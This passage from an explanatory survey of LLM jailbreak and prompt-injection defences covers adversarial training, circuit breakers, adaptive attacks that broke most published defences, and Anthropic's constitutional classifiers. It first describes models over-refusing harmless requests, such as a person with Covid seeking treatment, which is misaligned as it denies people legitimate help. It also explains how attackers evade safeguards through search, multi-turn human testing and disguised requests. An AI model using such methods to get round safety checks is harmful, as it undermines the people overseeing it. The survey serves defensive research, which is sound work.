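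Extra reasoning and adversarial training may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training data. Adversarial training makes more attacks familiar, so the model can use its reasoning to apply the developer's rules to them. In the paper's experiments, which included open models and attacks on images, extra reasoning helped more in models that were already robust. If this is right, longer reasoning can add to the robustness gained in training but cannot replace it.

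### Over-refusal

Training a model to refuse more attacks tends to make it refuse more harmless requests too. A shopkeeper may ask how shoplifters work in order to stop them, and a model that has learned to associate shoplifting with refusal may decline to answer. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of this problem, contains 250 hand-written safe questions that look like dangerous ones. It found the problem in several leading models of the time and attributed it to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words instead of the meaning of the request.

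By 2024, XSTest had become too easy. Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its questions properly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, therefore built a much larger test automatically:

1. An open model with few restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each prompt into five that were meant to be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal.
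3. Three other models voted on whether each result was really safe, and only those with a majority stayed in the test.

This produced 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues selected about 1,000 especially difficult ones, and added 600 harmful prompts so that a model could not do well by answering everything. Some harmful prompts remain in the harmless set. They calculate that if 10% of the prompts had been harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful.

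Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families. The models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Newer models usually did better than their predecessors. They also tested several defences against jailbreaks and found that many of them greatly increased over-refusal.

Safer models tend to be less useful, so a fall in attack success is hard to interpret alone. The model may simply be refusing more requests of all kinds. This correlation does not prove that every improvement in safety must reduce usefulness, and newer models could not have improved in both if the trade-off were fixed.

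### The dispute over circuit breakers

Circuit breakers can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that Llama 3 8B refused 4% of the prompts tested from OR-Bench's set of 80,000 before the training and 38.5% afterwards. The method had seemed to avoid this trade-off because the models in the original tests stayed almost as good at conversation.

The *breaking circuit breakers* discussion on the forum LessWrong showed why the two results differed. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the circuit-breaker model refused far less than Claude 3 Opus, then one of Anthropic's leading models, as the original paper had reported. One participant also pointed out that the developers had trained the model on XSTest's questions, as examples of behaviour to preserve. XSTest is a well-known set of harmless questions that resemble harmful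 ones, and OR-Bench contained different questions of this kind.

One tester thought the model had become more sensitive to particular words. It refused to help someone who said they had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to help a person worried about a neighbour who dealt drugs. Another tester doubted that sensitivity to words fully explained the refusals, because the model correctly refused harmful requests that contained no obvious trigger words, including some in French. A third saw little harm in refusing oddly worded requests, such as one that asked for help installing Python without any illicit activity.

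How much the increase matters depends on how often real users write harmless prompts that look harmful. If a service gets a million requests a day and 20,000 of them are prompts like this, it wrongly refuses 800 a day at a 4% refusal rate and 7,700 at 38.5%. With only 100 such prompts a day, those numbers fall to 4 and about 39. WildChat is better evidence about the average customer, while OR-Bench shows more clearly what happens to people who ask about medicine, crime or security for good reasons.

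### Lost ability and newer methods

Adversarial training can also make a model's ordinary answers worse. Fu and colleagues had a large model compare their trained models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Answer quality fell after training. The trained models still won close to half of the comparisons or more, but text-davinci-003 is a low standard.

Some newer methods, such as AttentionSwitch, latent adversarial training and training on combined attack skills, reportedly cause only small increases in over-refusal or small losses of general knowledge. Those results come from different models and tests, so they don't establish which method has the best trade-off between robustness and these side effects.

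The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained usually kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary text. Maintaining accuracy is easier for a model that only sorts emails than for a chatbot that does thousands of different things. Longer reasoning, unlike most defences, tends to improve ordinary answers, but it requires extra time and computation on every request instead of once during training.

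## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks that researchers picked in advance or ran with standard settings. Real attackers don't have to limit themselves to these. Developers have to finish training a model before they release it, and after that anyone with an account can see how it responds to attacks, drop those that fail and build on those that partly work.

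### Why moving second helps

Let $s(\theta,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a model with weights $\theta$. The developer wants it low and the attacker wants it high. For any set of possible models and attacks,

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{a}\; s(\theta,a)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{a}\,\min_{\theta}\; s(\theta,a)$$

On the left, the developer commits to a model and the attacker then picks the best attack against it. On the right, the attacker commits to an attack and the developer then trains a model to stop it. The attacker never does worse by going second and usually does better. Suppose a developer can train a model to resist role play or ciphers, but not both. If the attacker goes first, the developer trains against the chosen attack, which then always fails. If the developer goes first, the attacker uses whichever attack the model wasn't trained to resist, and it always works.

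A test on published jailbreaks uses attacks that were already on record when the developer trained the model, whereas attackers in deployment can adapt to the trained model. Methods such as R2D2 try to imitate deployment by searching for new attacks throughout training, but they use only one kind of search and stop searching when training ends.

The inequality assumes that the attacker can find the best attack. A black-box attacker has to learn about the model from its replies, so the advantage of moving second depends on how much each reply reveals and how many attempts they can make.

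Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this advantage in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a routine job, such as judging a research paper or answering a support ticket. An attacker who controls part of the input tries to make the model reveal a secret or make a wrong decision. Most scenarios therefore involve prompt injection or leaked data, not jailbreaks. A second language model plays the attacker and gets up to 15 rounds. Its context includes its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model starts each round with no record of them, like a chatbot whose user opens a new conversation.

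Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both parts, in 945 contests. The attacker's opening attempt never worked against Opus or GPT-5.4, and it worked 1% of the time against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

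An attacker with 15 tries would succeed more often than one with a single try, even without learning anything between tries, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none.

The successful attacks were also quite specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks, 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% worked on a different one. A developer who tests a new model on attacks collected from other models would therefore miss most of what an adaptive attacker could find. Transfer between models also depended heavily on direction. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

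In an experiment that is more encouraging for defenders, they added a paragraph to the model's instructions telling it to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this lowered the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. Attacks that relied on forged authority stopped working in two scenarios, even though the attacker still had 15 rounds to find a way around the new paragraph. But in a scenario where the model had to protect a password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. A targeted fix can hold against a persistent attacker with few attempts, provided the attacker can't exploit another weakness instead.

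### The breaks of 2024

Adaptive attacks broke R2D2 early on. The best attack in HarmBench had succeeded on 61% of requests to it. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, reports a 100% success rate on a different set of 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" tested a standard prompt that worked on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 8% of requests to R2D2, an adversarially trained model. Adding an automatic search for a suffix barely helped. The researchers suspected that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular layout, a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a prompt with a different layout. That prompt worked on 90% of requests without any search. The remaining 10% required a search guided by the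 model's token probabilities, with a limit of 10,000 steps per run.

The 90% result matters most for a medium-effort attacker, because anyone can paste a fixed prompt. The prompt was less effective on models such as Llama 2, which suggests that it exploited a gap specific to R2D2. The attack also had to be tailored to GPT-4o. The standard prompt never worked on it, a version rewritten for GPT-4o worked on 72% of requests, and adding the search raised this to 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing against even a large collection of static attacks, such as HarmBench's, can greatly overstate a model's robustness.

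Circuit breakers failed next, at least against an attacker with full access to the model. In the original tests, attacks on the embeddings had succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the Mistral version and 9.6% to the Llama 3 version. Schwinn changed the optimiser and the starting text, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Both rates reached 100% when Schwinn generated 20 responses per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

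Schwinn did no tuning beyond these changes, so the original test had probably been too weak. But the same attack broke three ordinary models completely, and Schwinn acknowledges that it assumes unrealistically strong access when the target is a proprietary model, so the result is little evidence of what a customer with only a chat window could do.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced human testers used a chat window and could not see the model's weights or token probabilities, or write the opening words of its answer. Up to three testers worked independently on each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, each spending at most 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the successes.

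They tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT), DERTA and Cygnet. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer. Cygnet is a closed model from Gray Swan AI that uses methods related to circuit breakers. For comparison, they ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per human success |
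|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

Li and colleagues summarise their results as human testers succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. That is true of LAT and Cygnet, but DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, and the testers succeeded on about half the requests against circuit breakers. Automated attacks also ranked the defences wrongly, since Cygnet did better than circuit breakers against them but worse against human testers.

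About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn of conversation. The automated attacks had only one turn, so the gap comes partly from the longer conversations and partly from the human testers. The comparison also lacks an undefended Llama 3 8B, which makes it hard to judge how much each defence slowed the testers down.

The testers had more trouble when a task required expertise. Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge using a method called unlearning. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to produce successful jailbreaks within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit. After 240 hours of work in total, the testers still succeeded less often than against any of the four other defences, but much more often than the automated attacks did. Li and colleagues released the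 537 successful jailbreaks from the two experiments, leaving out the model's answers and sensitive material.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

By 2025, most developers of new defences were still testing them on fixed prompts or with off-the-shelf attack programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences, each with a method they expected to suit it. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, later appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

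"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences using four kinds of search. Gradient search needs the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model trains on scores for its attempts. In evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth kind was a public contest for human attackers. The new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

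The table gives the automated results. The evolutionary search figures are from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Type | Meant to stop | Kind of search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
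| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 96% |
| RPO | Added instructions | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 94% |
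| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden test | Prompt injection | Evolutionary | 89% |

Of the defences in the study, only circuit breakers and RPO were built to stop jailbreaks. RPO just adds optimised text to the prompt, so circuit breakers are the only defence tested that trains a model against jailbreaks. Their training does not search for attacks, whereas adversarial training in the strict sense does. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that includes such a search has produced meaningful robustness. They did test one defence trained with a min-max objective, Data Sentinel, but it is a detector for prompt injections, and their attack got past it every time.

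The attack on circuit breakers also used much more than an ordinary account. The attacker was an unreleased model with no safety training, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Its score depended partly on the probability that the target assigned to a chosen harmful answer, which most chatbots don't reveal. For each request, it ran 32 sessions of five attempts. Nasr and colleagues chose these generous assumptions to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how little effort that would take.

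The evolutionary search had a more realistic budget of at most 800 queries per scenario. It worked from the system's responses, though against filters it also saw the filter's confidence score. The tests used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email, calendars and travel bookings.

MetaSecAlign is the most informative case here because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, and the original model went through the same tests. The training cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but it cut the success rate of the search only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, which is still few enough for a person to send in an afternoon, and a program could send them faster.

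The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. With no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in every scenario. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini cut the search's success rate to 47%, the lowest in these tests. Nasr and colleagues believe the search would break GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget. They expect running several searches in parallel to help more than extending a single one, since most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

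Knowing how the defence works also helped the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any such knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Keeping a defence secret therefore gives a company some protection, but not enough to rely on.

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and covered only prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

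However, hundreds of contestants together are a poor proxy for one medium-effort attacker. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, and only 1% to 2% worked against GPT-5 protected by MELON. The contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions, unlike an attacker who plants instructions in a stranger's email.

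### Automated black-box attackers in 2026

Two attacks from 2026 need only the target's replies, so they come closer to what a medium-effort attacker could use against a jailbreak defence.

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker model does better if it keeps training during the attack. In earlier automated attacks, the attacker model's weights stay fixed throughout the attack. Red-TTT updates them after each batch of attempts and resets them before the next harmful request. They compared it with the same attackers making the same number of attempts, 120 per request, without updates. The table gives averages over three ways of writing the prompts, on 200 requests from HarmBench.

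| Target model | 120 attempts without learning | 120 attempts with Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 55.9% | 72.4% |

In the one case examined more closely, an attacker that did not learn needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. The success rates depend on an automatic judge whose scores also guided the attack, but a different judge ranked the methods in the same order.

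The attacker in all these tests was a model with 7 billion parameters, far less capable than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues had found that attacks succeed much less often when the target is more capable than the attacker. Red-TTT suggests that many attempts and a little training during the attack can make up for much of that difference in capability.

Seeing the target's replies did not help every attacker. PAIR and TAP both use these replies, but their average success rates on these four models were between 5% and 25%, well below the rates for 120 independent attempts. The attackers that benefited from memory in Jain and colleagues' control experiment were leading commercial models, and a small model may be bad at learning from a list of failures.

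Hu and colleagues did not test any of the published adversarial training methods. The other attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), has been tested against three of the defences covered earlier. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) proposes it as a standard test for jailbreak defences, similar to the standard set of attacks for image classifiers. IHO trains an attacker model on a judge's scores for the target's replies. The trained attacker can then write prompts for requests, and even for target models, that were not part of its training.

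The next table shows results for 40 requests that the attacker did not train on, with up to 512 attempts per request. CAT trains a model on perturbed embeddings. The third column gives the best result among five other attacks with the same budget. One of the five, GCG, needs the model's weights.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | PAIR | Best of the other attacks | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40% | 72% | 80% |
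| Circuit breakers | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| LAT | 12% | 38% | 45% |
| CAT | 17% | 45% | 53% |

All three defences stopped more than half of the PAIR attacks that succeeded against the undefended model. Against IHO, circuit breakers made little difference, while LAT and CAT still blocked a good share of the requests that the undefended model would have answered. Adversarial training thus gave some protection against an adaptive attacker, but the attacker still got answers to about half of all requests.

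The true rates are lower, because the automatic judge often misclassified useless answers as harmful. Based on human checks, such judges can overstate success by up to an estimated 213%, making the reported rate about three times the real one. The correction was especially large for circuit breakers. One of the researchers labelled all the checked answers without knowing which attack or defence had produced each one.

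IHO also worked on a commercial system, GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model that its developer offers through an API with an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per request, an IHO attacker trained on GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on 85% of requests. One trained only on an open model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, succeeded on 92.5%, compared with 27.5% for the better of two rival attacks. Success rates remained high after the human correction.

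### Which attacks fit a medium-effort budget?

This table lists the attacks in order of attacker access, from most to least. Success rates in different rows are not directly comparable because the requests, judges and targets differ.

| Attack and target | Access | Effort | Success rate | Within medium effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn: circuit breakers | Model weights | 20 responses per request | 100%, up from 10–16% | No, because of access |
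| Andriushchenko and colleagues: R2D2, with search | Token probabilities | Up to 10,000 steps per run | 100%, up from 61% | Mostly no; few chatbots give this access |
| Nasr and colleagues: circuit breakers | Token probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts, private attacker model | 100% | No |
| Nasr and colleagues: MetaSecAlign (prompt injection) | Agent's responses | Up to 800 queries, median 37 | 96%, up from 2–5% | Yes |
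| Nasr and colleagues: human contest (prompt injection) | Agent's reasoning and actions | Over 500 people | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | Individuals yes, the crowd no |
| Jain and colleagues: three commercial models (mostly prompt injection) | Replies and success checks | 15 rounds | 8–17%, up from 0–1% | Yes |
| IHO: circuit breakers, LAT and CAT | Replies only | Up to 512 attempts per request, after training an attacker | 45–72% before human correction | Borderline |
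| IHO: GLM-5.3-Flash | Replies only | Up to 128 attempts per request, after training an attacker | 85–92.5% before human correction | Yes, with a ready-made attacker |
| Hu and colleagues: four ordinary models | Replies only | 120 attempts per request and a small attacker model | 72%, up from 56% | Yes, for someone with technical skill |
| Li and colleagues: circuit breakers, LAT and Cygnet | Chat window | Up to 30 minutes each for up to three people | 52–75%, up from 0–10% | Yes, though the testers were professionals |
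| Andriushchenko and colleagues: R2D2, fixed prompt | Text only | One tailored prompt | 90% | Yes |

The verdicts in the last column are based on the working definition of medium effort and are partly a matter of judgement. For IHO, they depend on whether somebody else has already trained the attacker model. The researchers say their code and models are public. If so, a medium-effort attacker needs only a rented chip and an account with the target's provider.

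### Do these tests assume too much?

Defenders can fairly object that some of these attackers have more access or more attempts than real ones, as Wang and colleagues do in their argument about bans and limited queries. Attack researchers have made similar complaints. *All you need to break LLMs* describes the computation behind Nasr and colleagues' attacks as unrealistic. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares black-box attacks under a shared cap of 100 calls to the target, and lowers the cap to 20 for one attack on newer commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

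The standard view in computer security is that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power, because attacks tend to get easier and someone will eventually find any weakness. Researchers increasingly accept this, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. But a company that only needs to stop medium-effort attackers can reasonably ask how well a defence works against them in particular.

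The objection about access holds for Schwinn's attack and for the 100% success against circuit breakers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. But people with only a chat window broke circuit breakers on half of the requests and LAT on three-quarters, and R2D2 failed against a single prompt that anyone could have typed.

Limits on queries don't help much against human attackers either. The 537 jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected contain 2,912 messages, an average of about 5.4 each. This leaves out failed conversations, but nobody can send very many messages in 30 minutes. Even automated attacks cost little. At one cent per query, 512 attempts at a request cost about $5.

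A better objection is that Li and colleagues' testers were skilled. Most had already worked on at least three leading models before release, so a newcomer would probably need longer than 17 minutes. However, a medium-effort attacker has days, and usually wants answers to a few related questions rather than 240 different ones. Another reason for caution is that all four defences in the study protected a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and larger models may learn more from the same training.

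Bans are the strongest part of the defenders' case, at least against automated attacks. IHO was meant to be tested on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant that gave them access for this kind of testing. They did not attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The attacker trained on Qwen2.5 shows that the most easily detected part of the work can be done elsewhere, but up to 128 harmful prompts per request would still reach the provider.

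A provider can also make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 57% of contests when the defending model had no record of earlier attempts and in 31% when it had one. When the attacker's instructions were rewritten to suit a continuous conversation, the rate fell further, to 15%. On most chatbots an attacker can clear this record by opening a new conversation, so the provider would have to track the account and any new accounts that replace it.

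## Do classifiers trained on attacks hold better than the model itself?

Nearly all the jailbreak defences that broke in those tests were changes to the model. Companies that sell access to powerful models also use safeguard classifiers, which are separate models or small detectors attached to the main one. These check what users send and what the model writes, and can block either. Developers train them on attacks too, but their job is much simpler than a chatbot's, and the best classifiers have held up much better against people with ordinary access. Classifiers can still fail, however, and Nasr and colleagues defeated four that were built to filter out prompt injections.

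### From written rules to a trained classifier

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and common medications.
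2. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks also writes new attacks, some of them spread over many turns.
4. Developers add a large pool of ordinary questions and answers, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything.
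5. They train the classifier on all of this and choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks.

Training a classifier on disguised examples is a form of adversarial training in which the correct output is a label, "harmful" or "harmless", instead of a whole answer.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off in the middle of a sentence. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the training loss for the output classifier was

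$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{text} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell\big(y,\,p_k\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate, after the first $k$ tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. The penalty $\ell$ grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the classifier for predicting the text itself, which steadies the training. Because every token counts, the classifier learns to react before the answer is finished.

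Developers can adjust the threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms without retraining. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits, such as refusing at most 0.5 percentage points more of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat and at most 5 points more of the prompts in OR-Bench. They also found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise generally improved robustness.

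### Why one narrow judgement is easier

Training a chatbot to refuse more attacks changes a model that also writes code, translates letters and answers medical questions. The training can make the model too cautious in all of these tasks, which causes much of the over-refusal in adversarially trained models. A classifier for chemical weapons only produces a score for that subject, so if it becomes too cautious, it mainly affects chemists and has little effect on people using the chatbot for other tasks, such as translation.

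A classifier also avoids most of the conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, because it isn't trained to help users, but an attacker can still write text that it misclassifies.

Checking the answer as well as the question also helps. A request can take almost any form, but the answer has to contain the harmful information in a form the attacker can use, and disguising it tends to make it less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers tried two attacks that hid the request in fragments and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

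Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first tried fine-tuning the models themselves on successful attacks. They report that the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers.

They also measured each layer's contribution, using a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming programme. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts. Most of the others probably failed because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it further to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that got past the model's own training, even though the testers had written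 their prompts against the full system.

Jailbreaks are hard to prevent even on a single subject. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping people make bombs. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attacks, producing three versions with different amounts of attack data. PAIR drew 338 suspicious answers from the original model but only one from the three trained versions combined, and that one was a false alarm. But a hand-written question that treated one kind of bomb as a public-policy problem worked on the trained versions in 10% to 60% of tries.

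Classifiers did better in that study, but each failed against at least one attack. The strongest, GPT-4o with a detailed checklist and no special training, resisted every attack except one of 321 published jailbreaks, which beat it every time. Wang, Hughes and colleagues gave attackers more than black-box access, including token probabilities and the classifier's instructions, so someone with an ordinary account would have found these defences harder to break.

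### The 2025 tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug-bounty programme. It invited 405 people, from university researchers to motivated newcomers, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They were offered up to $15,000 to find one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From usage logs and surveys, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. This averages about 26 hours each, which is well within medium effort.

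None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. The most successful tester matched an unprotected model's detail on six questions, and only by combining several methods. Many of the best scores came from rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or from very long answers that happened to include enough of the technical terms on the marking scheme, so attackers succeeded partly by exploiting the grading instead of getting past the classifiers.

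A partial success like this may not be enough for a long project. Suppose a weapon requires ten steps, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, and the chances are independent. The attacker gets all ten answers with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the classifiers could reduce the help attackers get by several orders of magnitude. Real attackers can return to failed steps and look for another method, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

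The more serious problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of those jailbreaks used techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, but all were static. When Anthropic applied the same improvements to the broader set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

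In February 2025, Anthropic then gave the public a week to adapt their attacks to a Claude model protected by classifiers, challenging anyone to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

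Participants spent about 11 hours each on average, and about one in 85 succeeded on every question. Those are poor odds for a single medium-effort attacker, but they are much less reassuring to a company worried about the best of several hundred, because someone got through within a week and could have shared the method.

The challenge was easier in some ways than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers against new attacks.

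### What changed in the 2026 version

Further testing found weaknesses in both classifiers. The output classifier did not have access to the question, so an answer in coded terms could look harmless, and the input classifier could miss a request scattered through a long text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces them with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. This is harder to fool but takes 50% more compute.

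Anthropic then cut the cost in two stages. It put a smaller classifier in front, which read everything and passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. A false alarm from this first check just leads to a closer look, so it can afford to be oversensitive. In the final version, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway. After each token, the probe calculates

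$$p_{probe} = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big)$$

where $\psi_t$ is a list of the model's activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Compared with running even a small language model, this costs almost nothing.

The probe needed a different training loss. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, and the 2025 loss penalises a classifier for giving low scores during the opening of such an answer. Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss most heavily where the average was highest. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score, while a single confident false alarm still raised the loss substantially.

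When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also examines the exchange. The system then decides whether to block the exchange using a weighted combination of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination caught more attacks than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

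Anthropic ran bug-bounty tests on each design. It counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk flaws | Attempts by testers | Flaws per million attempts | Added compute (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
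| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws. At the 2025 design's rate, they would find three or four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

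How long attacks took is more useful for judging medium effort. Testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the 2025 design, after 27 hours on average by their own estimate. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody found one against the final version in about 1,736 hours of work, and its only high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. A skilled person could therefore break the older design in less than a working week, though most testers never did.

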